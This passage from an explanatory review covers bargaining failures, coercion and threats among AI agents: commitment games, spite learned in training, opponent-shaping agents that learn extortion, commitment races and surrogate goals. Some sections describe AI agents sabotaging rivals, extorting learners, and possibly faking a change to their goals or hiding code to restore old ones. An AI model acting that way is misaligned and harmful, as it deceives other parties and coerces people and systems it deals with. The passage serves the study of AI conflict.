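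### Incompatible commitments

Better commitment may solve the problem of broken promises, but it creates another problem because players can also commit to demands. With the original bargaining range of 50 to 70, A might bind itself to accept no less than 65, and B might bind itself to accept no less than 45. Either demand alone would be acceptable to the other side, but together they add up to 110, more than there is to divide. The two sides therefore fight, even though they agree about the odds and would both keep a bargain.

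Clifton illustrated this with a version of Chicken in which each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. As in Slantchev's crisis example, a player wins by visibly committing first, which here means throwing out the steering wheel. Both drivers therefore want to commit as early as possible, perhaps before they can see what the other has done.

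Suppose each driver must decide whether to throw out the wheel without knowing whether the other already has, and that both swerve if both keep their wheels. If the other driver has committed with probability r, committing earns an average of 1 − 11r and keeping the wheel earns −r. Committing is better when r is below 10%, so if both drivers think r is lower than that, both commit and crash.

Letting the drivers watch each other may or may not help. A country that monitors its rival may catch it building a doomsday device and react before the device is ready. But throwing out the steering wheel only helps a driver if the other driver can see it, so better visibility also makes commitment more attractive.

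### Would AI systems find it easier to settle?

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, applied this work to future AI systems with general abilities. Their taxonomy appears in the part of the series titled *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, which calls a conflict costly if everyone involved would have preferred some other outcome. It gives three main reasons why rational agents might end up in one:

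- They have private information and can't disclose it, or have a reason not to.
- They can't commit to a peaceful settlement.
- They fail to coordinate, for example by making incompatible commitments.

Agents may also have preferences, such as spite, that make conflict less bad for them or even attractive. Clifton and colleagues argued that the list is complete apart from a few implausible cases. In one of these, two hunters in a Stag Hunt both go for hares although each would have joined the other for a stag.

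The first two problems might be easier for AI systems than for people, because a program can let others read its code. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a simple solution to the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. The commitment has to be conditional, because no player can bring about mutual cooperation in this game by committing to an action regardless of what the other does (*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, 2025).

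Requiring identical code is fragile, because two cooperative programs that differ by one character would defect against each other. Another program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates how its opponent would play against it and does the same. When two copies meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, until one of the simulations happens to cooperate outright. Each simulation above it copies that choice, so both programs cooperate.

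DiGiovanni and Clifton extended this approach to private information. In the earlier example, a strong B might invite inspectors to confirm its strength. But suppose the inspectors would also find a weak point that A could attack. B would get 50 from A's safe offer but lose 20 in the attack, so it would rather stay silent and fight for an expected 50. B could instead use a program that reveals its secrets only to a program committed to leaving the weak point alone and taking 80 if B proves weak or 40 if B proves strong. A and both types of B would then be better off than in a war.

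They proved that agents with devices like these can reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium, as long as each agent gets at least the payoff the others could hold it down to. But this kind of peace depends on a threat, because the devices punish anyone who breaks the agreement. As with the folk theorem for repeated games, very unequal deals can also be equilibria.

Language models can already play simple versions of these games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time, even after the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names from the code. They then had models write programs to play against each other, and let each model read its opponent's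 last program before writing its next. Some models were told to deceive where it helped, and their programs used feints but did not score much higher than their opponents. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, found in simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma that programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other.

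These programs are short and control everything the player does. A real agent would have to prove that the code it shares governs its behaviour, and sharing that code could expose its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed that agents put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies could inspect each other and report only what both sides had agreed to reveal. They acknowledged that no AI system or human institution then had the abilities their model requires. Agents from different developers might also be unable to read each other's commitments, especially if these are encoded in the weights of a neural network.

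Clifton and colleagues gave further reasons for doubt. AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts before they become able to inspect each other or design more trustworthy successors. An agent that stops to build such a successor may fall behind its rivals. And a very complex agent's willingness to fight may be impossible to summarize, so others could discover it only by running simulations that require a lot of computation.

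Small improvements could even make things worse. An agent whose threats become more believable may make more of them, and some of its targets will still refuse. Agents that can commit may also make incompatible commitments, because an agent may have to commit before it knows what others have done. They could reduce this danger by agreeing to bargain again under a second set of rules if their first commitments clash, but this helps only if they don't clash again under those rules.

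### Coercion without fighting

Even when none of these obstacles applies, a settlement avoids fighting but not coercion, because the terms depend on how much each side could hurt the other. Suppose A acquires a weapon that raises B's cost of war from 10 to 25 but doesn't change the odds of winning. B can now expect only 15 from a war, so it will let A have up to 85 instead of 70. In Fearon's model, where A makes a demand and B accepts or fights, A claims the full 85 if it knows that limit, and it never has to use the weapon. Under Nash's formula, which divides the savings from peace equally, the weapon would raise A's share from 60 to 67.5.

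Whether A is coercing B depends on what B would have had if A had stayed away. If B already owned the whole prize, everything it gives A to avoid a war is tribute, and the weapon raises that tribute from 70 to 85.

The weapon widens the bargaining range from 20 to 35, which should make a peaceful deal easier to find, though it shrinks B's share. Buying the weapon can also waste resources even if there is no war. If it costs 12, A still gains 3, but the two sides together are 12 worse off.

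War may be most likely while A is building the weapon. B can expect 30 from a war now, but may get as little as 15 once the weapon is ready. Unless A can commit to leaving B at least 30, or give B enough beforehand, B has a reason to attack now.

This view is therefore compatible with much of the first one. The payoffs can give A a reason to threaten, while the losses from fighting give both sides a reason to agree before A carries out the threat. The two views differ more over how often threats end in harm, which depends on how often the obstacles to a settlement arise.

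Threats will sometimes fail, and some proposals are meant to make those failures harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes an agent that has an extra goal, such as preventing some harmless event, and responds to threats against that goal exactly as it responds to threats against what its owner really values. Clifton and colleagues give the example of a threat to simulate clouds, which would hurt nobody if a blackmailer carried it out.

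The blackmailer must believe that the agent will respond this way and must have a reason to choose the harmless threat. A developer could supply that reason by making the agent give in slightly less often to the real threat. Unlike a commitment never to give in, the extra goal lets the blackmailer collect as much as before.

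## The view that learning decides

On the first two views, a player works out what to do from the current game. On the third, it acts on a disposition it got earlier from selection or training. The best evidence for this view comes from models and experiments that keep the payoffs the same and change only how the agents are selected or trained. Some of the agents then cooperate, while others cheat or extort.

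### How spite can spread

Biologists call an animal spiteful if it harms itself to harm another animal more. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) showed that natural selection can spread spite when success depends on beating the particular rival an individual meets, even though a spiteful animal does worse than it could have.

Their example is the Hawk–Dove game, which biologists use much as political scientists use Chicken. Two animals want a resource worth 1. Two Doves share it, and a Hawk that meets a Dove takes all of it. Two Hawks fight, which reduces their combined payoff by 2, so each ends up with −0.5 on average.

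| Payoff to the animal playing | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −0.5 | 1 |
| Dove | 0 | 0.5 |

If a strategy spreads when it earns more than the population's average, a mixture of half Hawks and half Doves is stable, with both averaging 0.25. The same table of payoffs leads to a different result if the loser of each contest switches to the winner's strategy. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 1 and the Dove gets 0, so the Dove becomes a Hawk. Two Hawks score the same as each other, as do two Doves, so neither animal switches. The Doves therefore die out, and everyone averages −0.5.

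A milder form of rivalry has a similar effect. If success is an animal's own payoff minus a tenth of its rival's, the stable share of Hawks rises from 50% to 61%. Subtracting a fifth raises the share to 75%, and subtracting a third or more leaves only Hawks.

Firms can face the same pressure. Schaffer argued in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that firms that don't maximize profit can survive competition when firms are large enough to affect the market, although economists have often assumed otherwise. Giving up some profit makes a firm less likely to survive, but the firm may still outlast its rivals if doing so costs them even more.

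Spite spreads more easily in small groups. *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* explains this with a model by Forber and Smead, in which meeting a helpful individual raises your payoff from 1 to some larger number. A spiteful individual gives up a little of its own payoff to withhold this help from others. Nobody can meet themselves, so a helpful individual has one fewer helpful partner than a spiteful one. Suppose help raises a payoff from 1 to 5 and being spiteful lowers your own payoff by 0.1. In a group of 25, having one fewer helpful partner lowers a helpful individual's average payoff by 4/24, or about 0.17, so the spiteful do better. In a group of 100, it lowers that payoff by only about 0.04, so the helpful do better.

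Spite can also limit itself if spiteful individuals harm each other. Suppose help is worth 26 in a group of 100, so that spite would normally take over. If two spiteful individuals each lose an extra 1 when they meet, spite stops spreading once about 16 of the 100 are spiteful.

### Spite in AI training

An AI developer who trains many agents and keeps the one with the highest score also selects for success relative to rivals. Suppose two agents are tied for the lead with 100 points each, and one can spend 1 point to lower the other's score by 5. If it does, it wins 99 to 95. If the developer instead rewarded each agent in proportion to its own score, the agent would have a reason not to spend the point.

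Clifton calls spite a conflict-prone preference, meaning that an agent who has it would choose fewer settlements over a fight. Other examples are unforgivingness and a taste for risk. An unforgiving agent would rather punish someone forever than accept a deal other than its favourite.

In Fearon's example of a war over a prize of 100, both sides would rather accept any split that gives A between 50 and 70 than fight. Spite would narrow that range. If each side cares half as much about lowering the other's payoff as about raising its own, both prefer a split to war only if A gets between about 57 and 63. If they care equally about both, they are indifferent between war and a split of 60 for A and 40 for B, and at any other split one side prefers war.

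Tournaments between programs create a similar incentive. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players can sometimes secretly subtract 100 points from their opponent's score without losing any themselves. Doing so can improve a player's rank even though it doesn't raise their own score. The incentive is strongest with only two participants and usually shrinks as more people enter, because a randomly chosen opponent is less likely to be a close rival. Oesterheld also notes that prizes for the top few places encourage gambling, which could favour the taste for risk on Clifton's list.

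Oesterheld's remedy is to divide the participants into two groups. Each program plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so it gains nothing from hurting its opponents. But each program then meets only about half as many opponents, so its score is a less reliable measure of how good it is.

Training could also produce spite in ways that don't involve ranking. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that spite could work as a commitment. If other agents know that an agent likes hurting those who refuse it, they have reason to give in. When they do, the spiteful agent scores well even if training measures only its own payoff. An AI could also learn vengefulness by imitating people, or learn to punish where it is useful and keep doing so where it serves no purpose.

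Training may not remove an excessive punishment that an agent has learned. Suppose two agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single defection forever. As long as both cooperate, neither punishes the other, so training has no chance to make the punishment milder. Developers may then deploy an agent with a very harsh response that they have never seen.

Macé and colleagues propose judging agents by their own scores, using fewer zero-sum games, and leaving spiteful examples out of the data that agents imitate. They aren't confident that this would work on an AI whose goals had already diverged from its developers' intentions. Researchers don't yet know how much motives learned early in training shape an AI's final goals. They also need a way to tell spite from useful punishment, since an agent that never punishes is easy to exploit.

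### Why punishment outlasts reward

Selection can also affect whether agents use rewards or punishments. In *Incentives and Opportunism*, Hilbe and Sigmund (2010) modelled players who meet in random pairs, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the recipient 4. The recipient can then give up 2 to reward a donor who helped, adding 2 to the donor's payoff, or to punish one who didn't, subtracting 2. Donors sometimes know how the recipient has treated others. Players tend to copy those who do well.

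In the long run, most players in the population punish and don't reward. They help by default and refuse only when they know that the recipient provides no incentive to help. Since these players all punish, almost everyone helps.

Rewards disappear because, once everyone cooperates, players who reward must do so every time they are helped. Suppose everyone helps and rewards, and each player is the donor once and the recipient once. Each player gains 4 from being helped and 2 from being rewarded, and loses 1 by helping and 2 by rewarding, for a total of 3. A newcomer who helps but only punishes never has anyone to punish, so they keep the 2 and end up with 5. Other players copy them, and the rewards die out. This happens even when rewards benefit everyone. If a reward took 1 from the giver and were worth 3 to the player who received it, a population of rewarders would earn 5 each. Punishers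 would still take over, and everyone would then earn 3.

But rewards can help cooperation get started. In a population where nobody helps unless they know they will gain by it, a punisher loses 2 each time a donor doesn't know about the punishment and refuses. Punishers gain from punishing only if donors know whom they are dealing with more than a third of the time. Rewarders reward only donors who have helped them, so they can spread when donors have less information. Once rewarders are common, helping by default earns more than refusing by default. Punishers can then replace the rewarders.

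Hilbe and Sigmund simulated a population of 100 in which donors knew nothing about recipients. On average, the population took about 500 random changes of strategy to escape from defection when rewards were available, and almost 500,000 when they weren't.

This model supports the view that history matters. When information is scarce and rewards are unavailable, a population that neither helps nor punishes can last for a very long time, and so can one that does both. The payoffs are the same in both populations, and the population's past determines which one a newcomer joins.

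Experiments with people fit the model only partly. In one experiment that Hilbe and Sigmund discuss, people played 50 rounds with the same three partners, and rewards worked better than punishments, probably because participants treated a reward as a favour to return and stopped rewarding partners who didn't reward them. The model leaves out both this reciprocity and retaliation by people who have been punished.

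People also help and punish when they know they are anonymous, even though they gain nothing from it in the experiment. Hilbe and Sigmund think this disposition evolved because our ancestors could rarely be sure that nobody was watching. Even a picture of an eye can make people more generous. If they are right, the disposition has outlasted the conditions that made it beneficial.

### Agents that shape each other's learning

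Researchers can test this view directly with machine learning, because they can change an agent's training without changing the game. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward.

In an early example from the AI company DeepMind, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) trained two agents to gather apples in a shared world. Each agent could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game, but firing earned no reward in itself. The agents left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but learned to fire when apples were scarce so that they could gather them alone. This was brute force rather than coercion, because the agent that fired demanded nothing from the other.

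The payoff view would predict the effect of scarcity. But agents with larger neural networks fired more often at every level of scarcity. In another game, where two wolves could hunt together, agents with larger networks cooperated more. So the ability to learn more complex strategies made agents more hostile in one game and more cooperative in the other.

These agents were naive learners, which treat other agents as a fixed part of the environment. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, naive learners usually end up defecting, although the game also has equilibria in which both players cooperate. Defecting gives each learner a higher payoff against its partner's current strategy, and the learner doesn't take into account that its partner will respond by cooperating less.

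Opponent shaping means acting to influence how another agent learns. Write V(x, y) for an agent's payoff when it uses strategy x and its partner uses y. A naive learner changes x to increase V(x, y), treating y as fixed. The algorithm Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) instead changes x to increase V(x, y + Δy), where Δy is the change the partner will make when it next learns. Since Δy depends on x, an agent may accept a lower payoff now if this teaches its partner to cooperate.

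#### Extortion that turns into cooperation

An agent that can teach its partner to cooperate can also teach it to accept a bad deal. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) studied agents that could watch their partners learn over many games. The agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

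These learning-aware agents discovered extortion strategies like those of Press and Dyson when they played against naive learners, though nobody had programmed them to extort. In one experiment, the agent first got its partner to cooperate, then exploited it towards the end of their series of games.

Meulemans and colleagues then let two learning-aware agents that had become extortioners train against each other, and both became cooperative. In the earlier result, two extortioners ended up defecting forever, but their strategies were fixed. With the same payoffs, an extortioner with a factor of 3 gets 1 against another extortioner, but would get 1.91 by always cooperating. Each therefore gives the other a reason to cooperate more, and agents that are still learning can respond to it.

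Learning-aware agents trained only against each other from the start stayed in mutual defection, because they never saw how their behaviour changed a naive learner. Cooperation emerged when the group contained both naive and learning-aware agents. Playing against naive learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to switch from defection to extortion, and playing against each other gave them a reason to switch from extortion to cooperation.

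Small changes to the learning method also had large effects. LOLA agents cooperated when they looked only a few learning steps ahead, but when they looked many steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both scored badly. In the mixed group, switching to an older method that incorrectly weighed present and future games led all the agents to defect.

Shaping isn't always bad for the agent being shaped. In a second game, two players gather apples that grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river, and either player can temporarily freeze the other. The learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more than their share of the cleaning, but also to freeze the other player less often. The naive partners earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods.

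#### The same payoffs, with and without cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues had to set up the two kinds of learner separately. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that a single agent can play both roles. It can adapt to its opponent during a game by using its memory of earlier rounds, while training slowly changes its underlying strategy from game to game. Adapting within a game without changing the network is called in-context learning.

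Each game was a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds with the same payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. An agent played half its training games against another learner and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy had randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the agent which kind of opponent it faced. Weis and colleagues trained some agents with a standard method that learns from rewards and others with a new method that also predicts how the game will continue. Both kinds of agent learned to cooperate with other learners.

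They then changed the training in two ways. In one version, they told the agents at the start of each game which fixed strategy they faced, or that they faced another learner. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies.

| Training | Result between learners |
|---|---|
| Half against learners and half against varied fixed strategies | Cooperation |
| The same opponents, but agents know whom they face | Mutual defection |
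| Only another learner | Mutual defection |

The payoffs in each round were identical in all three versions. Weis and colleagues explain the difference by whether the agents had to learn to adapt during a game, and they tested this explanation step by step:

1. They trained an agent only against the varied fixed strategies. It learned to work out which strategy it was facing and to switch to a best response within the game.
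2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts to whatever pays can be taught to accept an unfair deal.
3. They took two of these extortioners and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during the game, and training then reinforced the change.

When agents train against both fixed strategies and other learners, the fixed strategies force them to keep adapting. This makes them vulnerable to extortion by the other learners, and mutual extortion leads to cooperation. An agent that knows which opponent it faces does not need to adapt during the game, so its partner has no adaptation to shape.

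This is the clearest evidence for the view that learning decides, because someone who knew only the payoffs couldn't have predicted which agents would earn about 1 a round by cooperating and which would earn about 0.

The results were less clear-cut with the standard learning method. In the second step, it produced an extortioner that averaged about 1.25 a round, more than the 1 from mutual cooperation, while the new method's extortioner averaged about 0.9. But in the third step, some pairs trained with the standard method moved towards cooperation and later fell back into mutual defection. Which pairs did so depended on the random numbers used to start the training.

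### Are training rewards just payoffs?

A defender of the payoff view can reply that training rewards are payoffs too. In the Hawk–Dove example, the table stayed the same, but the measure of success did not. If an animal succeeds by beating its rival, the payoff that matters is its own minus its rival's:

| Payoff minus the rival's | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0 | 1 |
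| Dove | −1 | 0 |

Hawk is now the better choice against either opponent, so the payoff view predicts that everyone will become a Hawk. Morgan and Steiglitz also argued mathematically that selection for beating a rival works exactly like ordinary selection in a game with altered payoffs.

Some biologists go further and deny that this kind of behaviour is spite. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) argued in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* that when animals seem to evolve to harm others indiscriminately, they benefit from the weaker competition. In their models, true spite evolves only if an animal can direct the harm at individuals less closely related to it. By the same reasoning, an AI that learns to sabotage its rivals in a ranked tournament is pursuing the reward its developers set.

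The reply also applies to some experiments that seem to produce cooperation through learning alone. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a computer search for a learning rule that would earn an agent the most over its lifetime. The resulting rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and experience, and had the highest average score in a tournament against established shaping methods. But 40% of the initial training lifetimes paired the rule with a copy of itself, and in those the search scored each copy by the average of both payoffs. This rewards mutual cooperation directly, as if the copies shared a goal.

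The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma poses a different problem for the payoff view. By the folk theorem, the game's payoffs allow both cooperation and defection as equilibria, and which one the agents reach depends on how they learn. Meulemans and colleagues describe the problem this way. A defender of the payoff view can accept all their findings and add that changing an agent's opponents changes what each strategy earns. In the mixed group, for example, constant defection by everyone was no longer an equilibrium, because an agent could do better by extorting the naive learners.

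Another experiment fits this account. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) paired a standard learning algorithm, which had failed to cooperate in earlier tests, with an agent designed to reciprocate. The standard algorithm learned to cooperate in all three of the simple games tested. It was still seeking its own reward, but its partner had made cooperation more rewarding.

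The second experiment in the table of results from Weis and colleagues is harder to explain this way, because the agents faced the same opponents for the same payoffs and differed only in what they knew. Game theorists treat players' information as part of the game, so the payoff view can accommodate this result too. But its prediction then depends on details of the training that nobody could infer from the payoffs.

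The two views lead to different predictions when an agent leaves training. Suppose a tournament has made an agent spiteful, and its owner then sends it to negotiate a contract, where nobody ranks it against the other side. It should stop wasting money on hurting its partner if it responds to the payoffs it now faces, but it may carry on if it has acquired a disposition. A defender of the payoff view could explain continued spite only by citing rewards that no longer exist, which is close to conceding that the agent's history determines its behavior.

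Few of these experiments test that case, because researchers mostly evaluate agents in the games used to train them. Lee and colleagues did apply a rule developed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, unchanged, to Chicken and the Stag Hunt. But the rule takes the new payoffs as an input and keeps training the agent in the new game, so the test provides little evidence about whether an old disposition would persist.

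### What carries over to larger systems

Most of these agents were tiny by modern standards. Weis and colleagues' agents each used a network with a memory of 128 numbers and had two possible actions. Language models also learn from context and encounter very varied behaviour in training, which is why Weis and colleagues expect similar methods could make much larger systems cooperate. But language models start with habits learned from human writing, and developers usually train them on tasks that don't involve other learners.

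Some of the findings do hold for language models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning in three two-player games: a Prisoner's Dilemma with the actions renamed A and B, and two games about dividing items. The models tended to cooperate at first but learned to play greedily in all three. This happened because each agent was learning to increase its own reward, so developers could produce greedy models without intending to.

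Piche and colleagues then trained models with an opponent-shaping method called Advantage Alignment. It reinforces actions that help an agent's partner when the agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the partner when the agent has done worse. The resulting agents cooperated with each other and punished greedy players. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained a naive learner against it, the learner moved towards cooperation instead of exploiting it. The training method therefore also affected cooperation in much larger networks playing the same games.

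The method requires access to both agents' rewards during training, though not afterwards. A single developer can arrange this easily, but companies that train their agents separately might not share the information. Their agents could also meet people and programs unlike anything in their training.

The length of the games may matter too. In theory, cooperation breaks down when rational players know which round is the last. Weis and colleagues used 100 rounds to approximate an endless game, which they considered good enough for networks this small. A more capable agent might learn to exploit the last round, so the cooperation the researchers observed could depend partly on the agents' limitations.

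These games also leave out much of what makes coercion dangerous. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst an agent can do is defect, and its partner always returns for the next round. In the apple game, a beam removes a player only temporarily. The mechanism that turned extortion into cooperation requires two agents to keep meeting and influencing each other's learning. An agent that could permanently disable the other side, or that had stopped learning, would not face the same pressure to cooperate.

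## Whether refusing threats stops them

The three views imply different outcomes for a target who never gives in. If payoffs determine whether agents make threats, a coercer who knows the target will refuse gains nothing by threatening and should leave the target alone. If agents act on dispositions they acquired earlier, some will threaten anyway. If rational agents usually settle, the danger is that the target has committed to refusing and the coercer has committed to punishing refusal.

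### The case for never giving in

In the one-shot example, a committed proposer earns 12q − 2 on average by making a threat, where q is the chance that the target yields. If the target always refuses, the proposer loses 2 by threatening and would do better to buy what they want or walk away.

Like any commitment, a policy of refusing threats works only if the target adopts it before the coercer commits to a threat. A target who decides case by case will yield to a committed coercer, and coercers who know this will keep making threats.

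An advanced AI might escape this problem by changing its own goals, as Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggested in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. It could give itself a strong aversion to ever yielding to blackmail and let potential blackmailers see the change. An agent normally has reason to keep its goals, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. But this change can serve the AI's original goals, because other agents treat the AI better once they know about the change.

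How well a refusal policy works depends on who is making the threats. Suppose a share s of the agents a target meets threaten everyone and punish every refusal. Another share, o, are opportunists who threaten only targets they expect to yield. Complying costs c and being punished costs h. A target known to yield loses c to both groups, while a target known to refuse loses h to the first group and nothing to the opportunists. Refusing is therefore better when

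s·h < (s + o)·c

With h = 6 and c = 4, as in the one-shot example, this means that s must be less than 2o.

| Always threaten (s) | Opportunists (o) | Harm from punishment (h) | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of yielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 10% | 6 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 30% | 20 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone facing a very powerful coercer. When the harm from punishment is 20, refusing is better only if s is less than a quarter of o, and this limit falls as the harm grows.

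The first group could include spiteful agents, agents that committed before they knew the target's policy, and agents that punish one target to impress others. The formula treats their share as fixed, but a coercer that is still learning may give up threats that never benefit it. Unbending strategies work against extortioners in the same way.

### Making the policy visible

Refusing deters only the opportunists who know about it. In the first row of the table, a target that refuses loses 0.6 if all the opportunists know, and 2.4 if none of them know and they all threaten and then punish. Refusing is better than yielding only if more than about 44% of them know.

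Miller and colleagues suggested that an AI could show others its code. An AI that wanted to keep the rest of its code secret could submit it to a program that revealed only its goals. But an AI would do even better if it could convince others that it had changed its goals when it hadn't. It might also hide a virus that later restored the old goals. Other agents would know this and look for evidence that is hard to fake.

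### Commitment races

The target would lose least by yielding to coercers who will punish refusal regardless and refusing everyone else. With the agents in the first row, its average loss is only 0.4. But an opportunist who learns of this policy has a reason to commit to punishing before approaching the target. The target then has a reason to commit even earlier to refusing.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this as a race among agents that care only about the consequences of their actions and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate. It will also give in to credible threats, unless it has a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the other does.

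An agent's place in the order depends on whether it learns about the other's commitment before making its own, not on when it commits. An agent that works out in advance what its rival will commit to has in effect moved second, so knowing more about a rival can be a disadvantage.

Each agent benefits from committing early, when it knows less, even though the agents as a group would benefit from learning more before any of them commits. Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely. Years later they meet, discover that they define bullying differently, and go to war. One AI considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get.

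These rules can clash. Suppose A and B must divide 10 units of energy, and B can use only 5 of them. Nash's solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 6.7 and B about 3.3, which is two-thirds of what each could use. If A follows the second rule and B the first, each sees the other's demand as bullying, even though neither intends to bully.

One objection is that people rarely make serious threats or fight damaging battles over them. Kokotajlo replied that an AI might be able to commit itself for life by altering its code, and that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than people are. He was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem, but thought the stakes were high enough to justify studying them.

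Another objection is that any AI capable of doing much damage would be clever enough to avoid the trap. A post titled *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still made the much weaker claim that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

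Agents might also promise to withdraw a demand if it clashes with someone else's. But a rival who knows about this promise can demand more and wait for them to back down. In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gave this as a reason agents might stick to unconditional demands.

### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

A target also has to decide what to refuse. Miller and colleagues consider two agents who must split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that won't settle for less than $80 withholds something until it gets what it wants, but so does an agent that asks for $50, or a barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. The first seems close to a blackmailer, while the other two seem reasonable. An AI with too broad an aversion to blackmail might refuse to buy coffee, or to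 pay an enemy to become an ally.

The problem remains if we compare each proposal with what would happen if the proposer were absent. Without the other agent there would be no $100 to split, so by that test the demand for $80 is an offer. An agent that refuses only threats would have to accept the remaining $20, and others who knew this could leave it with $1. To protect itself, it must also refuse some offers, so it needs a view about which offers are fair. Two agents with different views can then clash, as the two AIs did over bullying.

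### Redirecting a threat at something harmless

Refusal does not protect a target from coercers who will punish it anyway. The extra goals described earlier, called surrogate goals, are meant to make that punishment harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017.

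*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* gives an example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that makes such decisions, and he instructs it to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead.

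Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the one-shot example:

| Outcome | Alice | Bob, if she threatens advertisements | Bob, if she threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in | 10 | −4 | −4 |
| The agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat | −2 | −6 | 0 |

If the agent gives in 70% of the time, Alice averages 6.4 with either threat. Bob loses 4.6 on average when she threatens to run advertisements and 2.8 when she threatens to burn money. If the harmless threat, burning money, costs her slightly less to carry out, she has a reason to prefer it.

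Bob would like the agent to refuse every threat to burn money, because the burning doesn't hurt him. But if Alice expected that, she would go back to threatening to run advertisements.

#### Choosing the goal

Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, set out what a good surrogate goal needs. In his example, Alice fears death threats, so she adopts a strong aversion to platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. Such spheres hardly ever occur, so the aversion rarely interferes with her other goals. It would interfere even less if she objected only to spheres made to carry out a threat.

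The new goal should also be separate from the old one. An aversion to murder would be useless, because a death threat would target both goals at once. The aversion to the sphere should grow with the sphere's size, so that a coercer who wants a bigger threat will make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

Once Alice has the aversion, she has a reason to hide it, because people who know about it can use it against her. Baumann therefore thought it would be easier to announce the change before making it. Developers could also build a surrogate goal into an AI from the start.

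Baumann wanted threats against Alice to remain about as profitable as before. If they became more profitable, she would face more of them. If they became less profitable, coercers might punish her to discourage such changes, and the punishment would have to target something she already cared about. A commitment to refuse all threats also risks such punishment, though Baumann did not consider this a decisive argument against refusing.

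It is hard to keep the profit constant, because platinum may become cheaper or scarcer. Each side may also not know how attractive each threat is to the other side, a problem Baumann discussed in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018).

#### Objections to surrogate goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, argued that surrogate goals are unstable. Once Alice really cares about platinum spheres, she has a reason to protect that new goal with another surrogate goal, or to remove her aversion to the spheres. In a research agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation, Clifton adds that each new goal must be more attractive to threaten than the last, so she could end up giving away much more. Baumann replied that Alice could commit to keeping her new goals, though he wasn't sure how.

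Surrogate goals also do little against spite. A coercer who punishes only to keep a commitment may be content to burn money, but one who wants Bob to suffer would rather run the advertisements.

#### A test with language models

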